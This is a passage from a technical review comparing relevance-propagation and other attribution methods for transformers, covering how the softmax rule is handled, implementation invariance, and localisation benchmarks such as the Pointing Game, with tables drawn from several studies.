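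The same thing happens to Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. With zeros as the reference for both values and query-key scores, it gives patch 1 a relevance of 0.369 and patch 2 a relevance of −0.119, which add up exactly to the output. After the shift by ln 3, however, the −0.119 also moves to patch 1. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a similar finding for whole networks, where adding a constant to the input can change the maps of Integrated Gradients but not those of plain gradients. A conserving method can therefore still assign the competition for attention to the wrong patch if its reference point is arbitrary.

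Some of these shifts are harmless in a trained ViT. For example, a bias in the key projection adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. When relevance passes back through that projection, the epsilon rule assigns the additional relevance to the bias, so the patches' relevance doesn't change.

Content that all tokens share is more of a problem. If every token contains the same amount of some feature, and this feature raises all query-key scores equally, it has no effect on the attention weights. The rule still assigns it positive relevance in some patches and negative relevance in others. Neighbouring patches often have much in common, so this could plausibly affect real maps, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

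### The same function with different relevance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed that an attribution method should assign the same relevance to each input in both networks, a property called implementation invariance. The argument is that attribution divides credit for the output among the inputs, so the internal steps should not affect the result. Ordinary gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same overall slope whatever the intermediate steps. LRP replaces slopes with other ratios, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

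*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (November 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks this property. Let $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If a program multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the rule splits the 24 equally between $x_3$ and the product $x_1x_2$, so $x_3$ gets 12 while $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each. If the program multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

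| Order of computation | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, in any order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The third row uses the general form of the rule from Achtibat and colleagues, which gives each of $N$ factors an equal share of the relevance. This rule would remove the ambiguity here, but the program would have to recognise all three factors as one product. Leave-one-out does not depend on the grouping, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero, but its effects add up to 72, so it does not conserve the score.

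Attention without a softmax has the same structure. Computing $(QK^\top)V$ gives half the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while computing $Q(K^\top V)$ gives half to the queries and a quarter to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tested this on two small networks that classify MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with each pixel as a token. The networks had the same weights and about 85% accuracy, and differed only in the order of multiplication.

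| Method | Correlation between the two networks' maps | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP's maps were similar but not identical for the two networks. They had almost no linear correlation with the effect of setting single pixels to zero (leave-one-out). Integrated Gradients passed the invariance test but still disagreed with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not make a map match the effects of removing pixels.

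CP-LRP would give both networks the same map, because holding the queries and keys fixed sends all the relevance to the values in either order. In the three-factor example, this corresponds to giving all 24 to $x_3$ and nothing to the other two inputs. The result is consistent only because it leaves out two inputs that the output depends on completely.

Standard ViTs use softmax attention, which does not allow this regrouping because the softmax comes between the two products. The MNIST test is more relevant to models with linear attention, such as EfficientViT. In those models, the equal split would depend on the order of multiplication, which engineers choose to save computation.

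Halving relevance at each product can still change how patches rank in a standard ViT, even if the query-key path contributes nothing. At each attention layer, AttnLRP halves the relevance that passes along the value path but not the relevance that passes through the skip connection. A route through one attention layer therefore counts half as much as in CP-LRP, and a route through three counts an eighth as much.

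CP-LRP does not guarantee implementation invariance either if it uses certain rules for linear layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a convolutional network, in a setup where some image regions had no connection to the class score. An extra linear layer gave these regions connections whose effects cancelled exactly in the next layer, so the network's output stayed the same for every input. But an LRP rule that follows only positive contributions moved nearly all the relevance to these regions, because it ignored the negative half of each cancelling pair.

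The gamma rule approaches that positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows. The $\gamma$ values used for ViTs are much smaller, so the effect should be weaker, but it does not vanish. A ViT map from CP-LRP with the gamma rule can therefore depend on how the network is written as well as on what it computes.

### Agreement with removing words

The most direct comparison of the two attention rules comes from experiments on BERT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses leave-one-out as the reference, partly because LRP matches it exactly in a purely linear network. The experiments used two 12-layer sentiment classifiers, one for the short texts of SST and one for the long reviews of IMDB. For each token, the researchers blocked all attention to it and measured the change in the predicted class's score.

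Blocking a token this way removes it from every softmax, so the other tokens receive its share of the attention. AttnLRP tries to capture this effect, which CP-LRP omits, but CP-LRP did better on SST and the two were almost equal on IMDB. The table also gives the gap between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant words first, where a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap between curves | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap between curves |
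|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP's scores match the effect of removing single words much better than AttnLRP's do, but AttnLRP ranks the words slightly better when many are removed. According to the paper's introduction, CP-LRP lags behind on such ranking tests. On IMDB, however, it does better than AttnLRP. The table has no error bars, so the small ranking gap on SST may not mean much.

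The first row casts doubt on leave-one-out as a reference. Ranking words by their individual effects gave a worse result than either LRP method, and on IMDB the gap was less than half as large. A long review often repeats its opinion, so deleting one word may change little even if the model relies on many words like it. The IMDB curves also came from removing blocks of 16 tokens at a time, while leave-one-out removed single tokens. A correlation of 0.52 is therefore good evidence that CP-LRP better predicts the effects of single removals on SST, but weaker evidence that its maps are more faithful overall.

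Scaling the maps could also have affected the correlations. The researchers divided each map by its sum before comparing it with leave-one-out, which would reverse every sign in a map with a negative sum, and therefore the sign of its correlation. AttnLRP can produce negative sums even when the score is positive, as it did with the distractor token in the previous section. Some of its disadvantage on SST might come from this step.

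### Where the softmax rule hurts

The researchers also removed the softmax rule from some layers and kept it in others. The table shows the correlation with leave-one-out.

| Layers without the softmax rule | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

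On SST, most of the improvement came from the second half of the network. Removing the rule from layers 7 to 12 worked slightly better than removing it everywhere. When the researchers changed only one layer, changing layer 10 helped most and raised the correlation to 0.32.

The paper concludes that the softmax rule causes most of its errors in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results support only part of this. Changing layer 9 alone again helped, but removing the rule from the last three layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21. The best results on IMDB came from changing the first seven, eight or nine layers and leaving the last ones unchanged.

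*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* offers two possible reasons for the errors. One is that softmax turns equal scores into equal, nonzero weights, so relevance could spread evenly over tokens that contributed no evidence. This explanation seems to fit other softmax rules better than AttnLRP's, which gives no relevance to a query-key score of zero.

The other reason is that the rule extends the softmax's slope in a straight line, which can misjudge the effect of a large change. Suppose both patches in the two-patch example have a query-key score of 5, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. Setting patch 1's score to zero would lower its weight by 0.493. Extending the slope gives a drop of 5 · 0.25 = 1.25, which is more than the whole weight. According to the paper, the slope would carry too little information when scores are large and similar, but in this example it greatly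 overestimates the effect.

Comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP cannot isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half. The paper acknowledges that the difference reflects both changes. An experiment that kept the equal split but stopped relevance at the attention weights would separate their effects.

More importantly for image maps, the study did not test a ViT. BERT works on words and places its normalisation layers differently from a ViT, and masking a word differs from painting over an image patch. In pixel-flipping tests on ViT-B/16, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP performed slightly better than CP-LRP.

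Results from other language models favour AttnLRP more clearly. Achtibat and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7b, which also uses a softmax to select which of several sub-networks process each token. They checked how often the token ranked most relevant lay inside the correct answer to a question. It did for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. The two methods also treated the gated layers differently, so attention may account for only part of the gap. The measure depends on the assumption that the model relies on the annotated answer, so it is closer to a localisation test than to a removal test.

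For one question about Mount Everest, AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the correct token in the text, while CP-LRP assigned much of it to the start-of-sequence token. Fixing the attention weights may therefore work less well in models where tokens without content receive a lot of attention. ViTs with high-norm background tokens could have a similar problem, but one example from a language model is weak evidence of this.

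### What a larger sum can settle

The clearest argument for fixing attention in vision transformers is conservation. In the ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, which used 200 images, CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance and the softmax rule kept 0.29. This advantage follows largely from CP-LRP's definition, since a linear layer conserves relevance whether or not the omitted path matters. In the two-patch example, CP-LRP retains the whole score but misses the patch with the largest effect. The figure of 0.82 therefore means that CP-LRP's map divides up nearly all of the class score, given the attention weights. It does not show that the queries and keys contributed only the remaining 18%.

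Achtibat and colleagues would dispute that the softmax rule loses the rest, because they count the relevance assigned to the softmax's built-in bias as preserved. Counting it makes the total add up, but the heatmap still shows only the relevance that reached the patches. Since that is 0.29 of the relevance, a patch that holds a fifth of the map's total does not account for a fifth of the score.

The softmax rule's better localisation on ViT-B does not settle the question in its favour either, because this apparent advantage may depend on the model. Nishankar and colleagues also report Pointing Game scores for complete methods on 100 images. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP, which fixes the attention weights, scored 0.70. On DeiT-B, HiLRP scored higher, at 0.90 against 0.84 for AttnLRP.

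In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, from September 2026, researchers had to choose between the rules in practice. They fine-tuned DINOv3 to recognise individual western lowland gorillas, then fitted a linear classifier that predicts an animal's sex from the model's internal features. They used LRP to see which parts of the photograph mattered. They chose CP-LRP because it gave better conservation, but they give no figures for this and did not compare the two rules in a removal test.

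Most of the relevance fell on the face and on anatomical regions associated with sex. In pictures of females nursing an infant, the infant often received relevance too, which suggests that the classifier may be using it as a shortcut. A map with fixed attention weights can show this shortcut if the infant's content contributes to the result, but it would not show whether the infant also redirects attention to or away from parts of the mother. To find that out, the researchers would need to remove the infant from the picture and check both the prediction and the attention weights.

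Zero was also an unsuitable reference for the study's pixel values. These ranged from 0 to 1, so multiplying by the input gave black pixels no relevance, and gorillas are mostly dark. The researchers instead used each picture's average colour as the reference, which they could do because an average colour has a clear meaning in a photograph. A query-key score has no equally obvious reference.

### Two numbers for each patch

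A single relevance value cannot describe both what a patch contributes when an attention head attends to it and how strongly it competes for that attention. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proposes SLALOM, which gives every token a value score for the first and an importance score for the second. A softmax over the importance scores determines the weight of each value score.

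The two-patch head fits this description exactly. Patch 1 has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, while patch 2 has a value of 0 and an importance of ln 3. Adding the same constant to both importance scores still leaves the head's output unchanged, but it no longer shifts attribution between the patches, because only the difference between the scores matters.

In tests on text, positive and negative words both had high importance scores but value scores of opposite sign. The word "the" had a positive value score but very low importance, so it had little effect on the result. The value scores agreed well with those from a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that scores each word separately. The importance scores were often better at predicting which words people focus on.

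These results come from text models, and two numbers per patch can only approximate the many heads and layers of a deep ViT. But using two maps would avoid having to give patch 2 an arbitrary share of the score, which both CP-LRP and AttnLRP require. The patch would be blank on the value map and prominent on the importance map.

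## Effects on the localisation of image evidence

The removal tests on language models don't show which attention rule works better on photographs. Most comparisons on photographs measure localisation instead, including three 2026 studies of vision transformers. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) points out that the Pointing Game and two related overlap measures share the assumption that a good map highlights a region overlapping the box a person drew around the object.

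### A tuned comparison on ViT-B/16

*Playing the Network Backward* gives the most detailed numbers. It compares the routing game with older methods on a ViT-B/16, using images from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-accurate object masks. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers picked the configuration that localised best on 50 validation images, then ran it once on 565 test images.

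The table gives the main results. The rows for rollout and DAVE come from the paper's appendix. The share inside the mask ignores the sign of relevance. The third measure is the share of the 1,000 most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask. Noise sensitivity is the largest change in the map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture, relative to the size of the original map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies. "Relevance and gradient" is the method that Chefer and colleagues proposed before GAE.

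| Method | Share inside mask (higher is better) | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Top 1,000 pixels (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Noise sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Rollout | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.537 | 8.06 | 0.208 |
| DAVE | 0.491 | 0.717 | 0.612 | 7.37 | 0.781 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 0.675 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
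| GAE | 0.533 | 0.743 | 0.649 | 7.62 | 0.525 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.823 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| Relevance and gradient | 0.615 | 0.878 | 0.782 | 7.60 | 1.062 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.816 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing game, untuned | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing game, tuned | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
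| Routing game, tuned and averaged | 0.698 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 7.80 | 0.441 |

The tuned routing game places the largest share of relevance inside the mask, and its lead over every older method is statistically significant. AttnLRP does better than the routing game on the other two localisation measures. Its most relevant point falls on the object slightly more often, and more of its 1,000 most relevant pixels are on the object.

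The researchers tuned some methods much more than others. They tried 672 settings for the routing game, 54 for DAVE, 15 for LRP with the gamma rule and 11 for AttnLRP, but only one for each of Chefer and colleagues' two methods. The $\gamma$ selected for the gamma rule and the stabiliser selected for AttnLRP's attention layers were the largest values tested, so a wider search might have improved both methods.

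This probably doesn't account for the whole lead, because the routing game would have led on this measure with most nearby settings. Around the selected setting, every temperature from 0.3 to 0.5 gave a share of at least 0.69 on the test images. Changing one of the other settings left the share at 0.67 or more, except for the most extreme shift towards stable tokens ($\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}} = -50$), which lowered it to 0.520.

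### Sharper routing, not fixed attention

Fixing the attention weights is not enough to localise image evidence well. The untuned routing game holds them fixed, and only 0.509 of its relevance falls inside the mask. AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the softmax, reaches 0.644, as does the LRP baseline with the gamma rule, which apparently lets the ordinary gradient through the attention block.

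Most of the improvement comes from the temperature $\tau$, which sets how strongly the routing favours large contributions. The next table shows results for different temperatures, with the other settings kept at their tuned values.

| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside mask | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.632 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.461 |
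| Top 1,000 pixels | 0.746 | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.629 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 7.64 | 7.48 | 7.31 | 7.00 | 6.97 | 7.13 | 7.42 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to the share inside the mask. Below 0.5, the share keeps rising, but fewer of the top 1,000 pixels lie on the object.

These two measures can diverge because the share depends on how concentrated a map is as well as on which pixels it ranks highest. Suppose an object patch has relevance 3 and two background patches have relevance 1 each. The object's share is 3/5, or 60%. Squaring every value gives 9, 1 and 1, which raises the share to 82%. The order of the patches stays the same, so the Pointing Game and every deletion test would give the same result. Lowering the temperature, unlike squaring the finished map, acts at every layer and can change the order. But concentration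 could still explain some of the routing game's lead, and squaring AttnLRP's maps would be a simple way to check.

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests the attention rule directly by letting the ordinary gradient through the attention block. With the tuned settings, this lowers the share inside the mask from 0.711 to 0.624 and the Pointing Game score from 0.825 to 0.743. This appears to be strong evidence for holding the attention weights fixed.

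However, the change also switches off the shift of relevance towards tokens that are stable under noise, because that shift works only on fixed attention weights. With the attention weights fixed and the shift set to zero, the share is 0.671. So 0.040 of the drop comes from losing the shift, and the remaining 0.047 from letting the gradient through. That 0.047 also includes the effect of replacing the alpha-beta rule with the gradient on the value path.

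The attention rule matters much less when the routing is less sharp. With the settings selected for faithfulness, which use a temperature of 0.7, letting the gradient through lowers the share from 0.549 to 0.543. In the untuned version, letting the gradient through lowers the share of top pixels on the object from 0.699 to 0.694. A sharp map still scores higher with the gradient let through (0.624) than the untuned map does with fixed attention (0.509).

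Convolutional networks need less tuning. The same untuned rule puts 0.619 of the relevance inside the mask on VGG-16 and 0.693 on ResNet-50. Tuning raises the ResNet-50 figure only to 0.719. This may be because a convolution mixes nearby positions, while attention can carry relevance to any patch in a single step. Nishankar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their own method, HiLRP, scores lower on plain ViTs than on hierarchical ones, but they did not test it.

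### What the sharper maps lose

The tuned routing game localises best when measured by the share inside the mask, but it does much worse than AttnLRP at pixel flipping, scoring 7.48 against 6.43 (lower is better). The plain gradient scored 8.08, so the tuned routing game achieves only about a third of AttnLRP's improvement over the gradient. The untuned routing game does better than the tuned one, at 6.97.

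In the temperature table, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 improves both localisation and pixel flipping. Below 0.7, localisation as measured by the share inside the mask keeps improving, but pixel flipping gets worse. Sharpening thus seems to remove noise at first, and then evidence that the model uses.

*Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharper routing can remove relevant evidence outside the mask. At higher temperatures, the heatmap still focuses on the object but also highlights parts of its surroundings. For the classifier that recognised boats partly by the water, a sharper map would look better but could hide the reason for the prediction.

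The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ has a similar effect. Starting from the routing game's settings for faithfulness, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1 increases the share inside the mask from 0.549 to 0.630 but worsens pixel flipping from 6.78 to 7.43. A larger stabiliser absorbs relevance at neurons with weak evidence, so it also favours the strongest routes.

The conflict is not equally severe for every method. The researchers also selected a second configuration of each method for faithfulness alone.

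| Method | Selected for | Share inside mask | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Removal of 39 × 39 squares (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing game | Localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 5.11 |
| Routing game | Faithfulness | 0.549 | 6.78 | 4.81 |
| AttnLRP | Localisation | 0.644 | 6.43 | 4.58 |
| AttnLRP | Faithfulness | 0.629 | 6.12 | 4.44 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | Localisation | 0.644 | 6.64 | 4.45 |
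| LRP with the gamma rule | Faithfulness | 0.614 | 6.40 | 4.60 |

AttnLRP's share inside the mask falls by only 0.015 when it reaches its best pixel-flipping score. The routing game's share falls by 0.162, and it still does worse than AttnLRP. AttnLRP is therefore the better choice on this model for someone who needs one map for both purposes.

Sharper routing also makes the map less stable. The tuned version's noise sensitivity is 0.729, compared with 0.166 for the untuned one. This is because sharper routing amplifies small changes in the contributions. For example, if a neuron receives contributions of 3 and 2.7 and a little noise swaps them, the first input's share of the relevance falls from 53% to 47% at a temperature of 1, but from 57% to 43% at 0.4. Such changes can build up over many layers.

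Averaging over altered copies of the image lowers the sensitivity of a tuned map to 0.441, but increases the time per image from 0.17 to about 8.7 seconds. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is right, since rollout is among the most stable methods in the comparison and has nearly the worst pixel-flipping score.

### The same settings on Pascal VOC

A method tuned on 50 pictures might suit only pictures of that kind. The researchers therefore kept the routing game's settings and ran it on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes with 20 types of object. They retuned the older methods on 556 validation samples from it, so any advantage from tuning went to the older methods. The test set had 2,743 samples, each pairing a picture with one class of object in it.

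| Method | Share inside mask | Pointing Game | Top 1,000 pixels | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.295 | 0.360 | 0.355 | 3.17 |
| Routing game, untuned | 0.323 | 0.517 | 0.489 | 2.67 |
| DAVE | 0.334 | 0.547 | 0.456 | 3.01 |
| GAE | 0.355 | 0.712 | 0.548 | 2.63 |
| AttnLRP | 0.404 | 0.602 | 0.542 | 2.31 |
| Relevance and gradient | 0.413 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 2.67 |
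| Routing game, tuned | 0.459 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 3.06 |
| Routing game, tuned and averaged | 0.456 | 0.599 | 0.571 | 3.14 |

The lead in the share of relevance inside the mask holds beyond the first dataset, so it is unlikely that the settings merely fitted that dataset. The weakness at pixel flipping also remains, and AttnLRP is again clearly better on that test.

On the Pointing Game, the two methods of Chefer and colleagues do far better than the routing game, which may be partly due to the scoring rule. Their maps have one value per patch, so the maximum covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, and the test counts a hit if any of those pixels lies inside the mask. This helps most when the object is small or thin.

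The class being explained also differs from the first experiment. The ViT predicts ImageNet classes, so the researchers left out people, for whom ImageNet has no suitable class, and matched each remaining Pascal VOC class to a single ImageNet class. For example, they matched every horse to "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. For a grey horse, the map therefore explains a score that may rightly be low. This makes the results a useful check on the ranking of methods, but weaker evidence of how well any of them explains the model's actual prediction.

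### DAVE's grid and box tests

Wróbel and colleagues reached a different ranking when they introduced DAVE. They used two tests on ImageNet pictures, both of which count only positive relevance.

The first test combines four pictures from different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. The researchers made 500 grids from pictures that the model classified correctly and confidently. They computed a map for one class at a time and measured how much of its positive relevance fell in that class's quarter. A uniform map scores 25%. The main text describes the test as a check on whether the map's highest point is in the right place, but the formula in the appendix uses the share of positive relevance.

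The second test measures the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box. The table lists the grid score first and the box score second, both in percent. DINO-B is a ViT trained without labels, and the researchers added a linear classifier to it.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 32.7 / 55.3 | 30.3 / 62.7 | 30.0 / 67.3 | 33.3 / 70.0 |
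| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 / 58.5 | 36.1 / 64.2 | 31.7 / 68.1 | 37.0 / 72.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 / 56.0 | 30.2 / 60.8 | 31.5 / 68.1 | 33.1 / 70.9 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 / 80.1 | 42.6 / 77.8 | 34.6 / 77.5 | 29.0 / 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 / 60.8 | 54.6 / 68.2 | 53.8 / 77.7 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
| Relevance and gradient | 55.0 / 80.8 | 55.5 / 79.6 | 52.3 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 / 78.6 | 63.5 / 82.2 | 65.8 / 82.4 | 51.3 / 83.4 |

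DAVE wins every comparison except the box test on ViT-B, where it scores 78.6, behind Chefer and colleagues' relevance-and-gradient method (80.8) and LeGrad (80.1). Its lead on the grid test ranges from under 2 points on ViT-B and DINO-B to almost 12 points on DeiT-III-B. In their ICML 2026 slides, Wróbel and colleagues claim state-of-the-art quality for pixel-level attribution. Their tables support this, since the two methods that beat DAVE produce only patch-level maps.

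A map can score well on the box test while barely responding to the class. On DINO-B, LeGrad scores 82.3 on the box test, close to DAVE's 83.4, but 29.0 on the grid, only 4 points above a uniform map. It places relevance where a single object usually is but hardly distinguishes between four objects of different classes, so the grid results are more informative.

Results on B-cos networks give some idea of how much DAVE's averaging contributes. These networks' built-in explanation already uses the effective matrix, so DAVE mainly adds the average over altered copies. On a B-cos ViT, DAVE raised the grid score from 79.7 to 84.0 and the box score from 69.4 to 78.6. On a version that begins with convolutions, the gains were only 0.8 and 4.0 points.

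### HiLRP on ten architectures

Nishankar and colleagues covered more kinds of network but used fewer images, with 100 for the full comparison. They ran the Pointing Game on two convolutional networks, two plain ViTs and six hierarchical or hybrid ones. The table shows HiLRP and six of the 14 other methods. LIME fits a simple model to the scores of many partly masked copies of an image.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM | Rollout | Gradient×Input | SmoothGrad | LIME | AttnLRP | HiLRP |
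|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | – | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.00 | – | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.84 | – | – |
| ViT-B | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | – | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | – | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
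| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | – | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | – | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | – | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

HiLRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, beats AttnLRP on five of the eight transformers and averages 0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP leads by eight images on ViT-B, and HiLRP leads by six on DeiT-B. Neither difference is large enough to show which attention rule localises better.

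HiLRP also differs from AttnLRP in more than the attention rule. It adds rules for operations that AttnLRP does not cover, and it uses a larger $\gamma$ in the linear layers than Achtibat and colleagues recommended for AttnLRP. AttnLRP's maps summed to zero on several of these networks in the conservation checks, but still scored well on localisation.

HiLRP's advantage is mostly on the hierarchical models. On the plain ViT-B, eight of the 14 other methods scored higher. Nishankar and colleagues write that HiLRP varies least between architectures and does worst on MobileViT-v2, but their table contradicts both statements. HiLRP's lowest score is 0.70, on ViT-B, and its scores span 0.28, compared with 0.10 for LIME on the same eight transformers.

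Grad-CAM's accuracy depends heavily on the network. It hits the object every time on Swin-B, MobileViT-v2 and MaxViT-S but only 55% of the time on EfficientViT-B2, so testing it only on Swin would not reveal the problem. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this failure to linear attention, which leaves no suitable spatial feature map at the end of the network for Grad-CAM to weight.

### Why the rankings disagree

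AttnLRP clearly beats DAVE in the routing-game study, where their shares inside the mask are 0.644 and 0.491. In the box test, on nominally the same architecture, DAVE beats AttnLRP by 78.6% to 60.8%. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this reversal.

Localisation scores depend partly on how they treat negative relevance. Suppose a map places 6 units of relevance on the object, 2 on one part of the background and −4 on another. The box test counts only positive relevance, which gives the object 6/8, or 75%. The routing-game study uses absolute values, which gives it 6/12, or 50%. Using absolute values penalises a map for showing evidence against the class in the background, even if that evidence is real. Maps without negative values, such as those of LeGrad and GAE, score the same either way.

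Scoring against boxes is also more lenient than scoring against masks. The box around a giraffe contains a lot of sky, and any relevance that a blurred map places there counts as correct. Wróbel and colleagues enlarged patch-level maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring patches. If a single patch has all the relevance, this leaves 56% of it within the patch and spreads the rest over its neighbours. That spread lowers the score more often with a tightly outlined mask than with a box.

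The size of the region with the maximum value affects the Pointing Game score. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the score under three rules. The first counts a hit if any pixel with the maximum value lies inside the mask. The second draws one of those pixels at random. The third averages each map over 16 × 16 pixel squares before finding the maximum.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Any maximum pixel | One random maximum pixel | Averaged over 16 × 16 squares |
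|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| Relevance and gradient | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| Routing game, tuned | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.888 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| DAVE | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.781 |

KernelSHAP performs best under the first rule because its highest region typically covers about 1,000 pixels. LRP with the gamma rule performs best under the other two. Pixel-level methods benefit from the averaging because a single noisy pixel can no longer determine the result. A fair comparison of pixel and patch maps therefore needs a common resolution.

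The studies also differ in tuning, as Wróbel and colleagues ran the older methods at their default settings. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) reports that, on two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer, LRP becomes less faithful when $\gamma$ is too low or $\beta$ too high. Defaults that suit one ViT may therefore put LRP at a disadvantage on another. But poor tuning can't easily explain DAVE's low score in the routing-game study, because the 54 settings tried there included the published ones.

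The networks probably differ too. The routing-game study used the ViT-B/16 from torchvision, Wróbel and colleagues used the official releases, and Nishankar and colleagues used timm. Training can change the results a great deal even when the architecture is the same. In the box test, AttnLRP scored 60.8 on ViT-B and 77.7 on DeiT-III-B. In the Pointing Game, HiLRP scored 0.70 on ViT-B and 0.90 on DeiT-B, while rollout scored 0.64 and 0.48. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between methods.

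The removal tests disagree for a simpler reason, which is that they remove pixels in opposite orders. Wróbel and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first and found that DAVE's curves were among the flattest, so it was good at finding pixels the model can do without. The pixel-flipping scores in the routing-game study come from removing the most relevant pixels first, and DAVE did worse than AttnLRP on that test. Both results can hold because a map can cover everything important and still be poor at identifying the most important pixels.

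### Large objects in the middle of the picture

All three studies depend heavily on ImageNet, where the object is often easy to find. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that the object of interest is in the centre of most ImageNet pictures and defines a score for how central each class is. A map can therefore localise well just by highlighting the centre.

*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) had already used this control. It gives every picture the same heatmap, a round Gaussian blob centred in the picture with a standard deviation of a quarter of the picture's width. A central square that covers a quarter of the picture contains just over half of the blob's total. The blob therefore scores about twice as well as a uniform map on a central object of that size, without using the picture or the classifier.

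The blob that Nishankar and colleagues used as a control did extremely well on the Pointing Game and had the highest score of all on average precision and intersection over union. Average precision measures how well relevance predicts which pixels belong to the object. Intersection over union is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the area they cover together.

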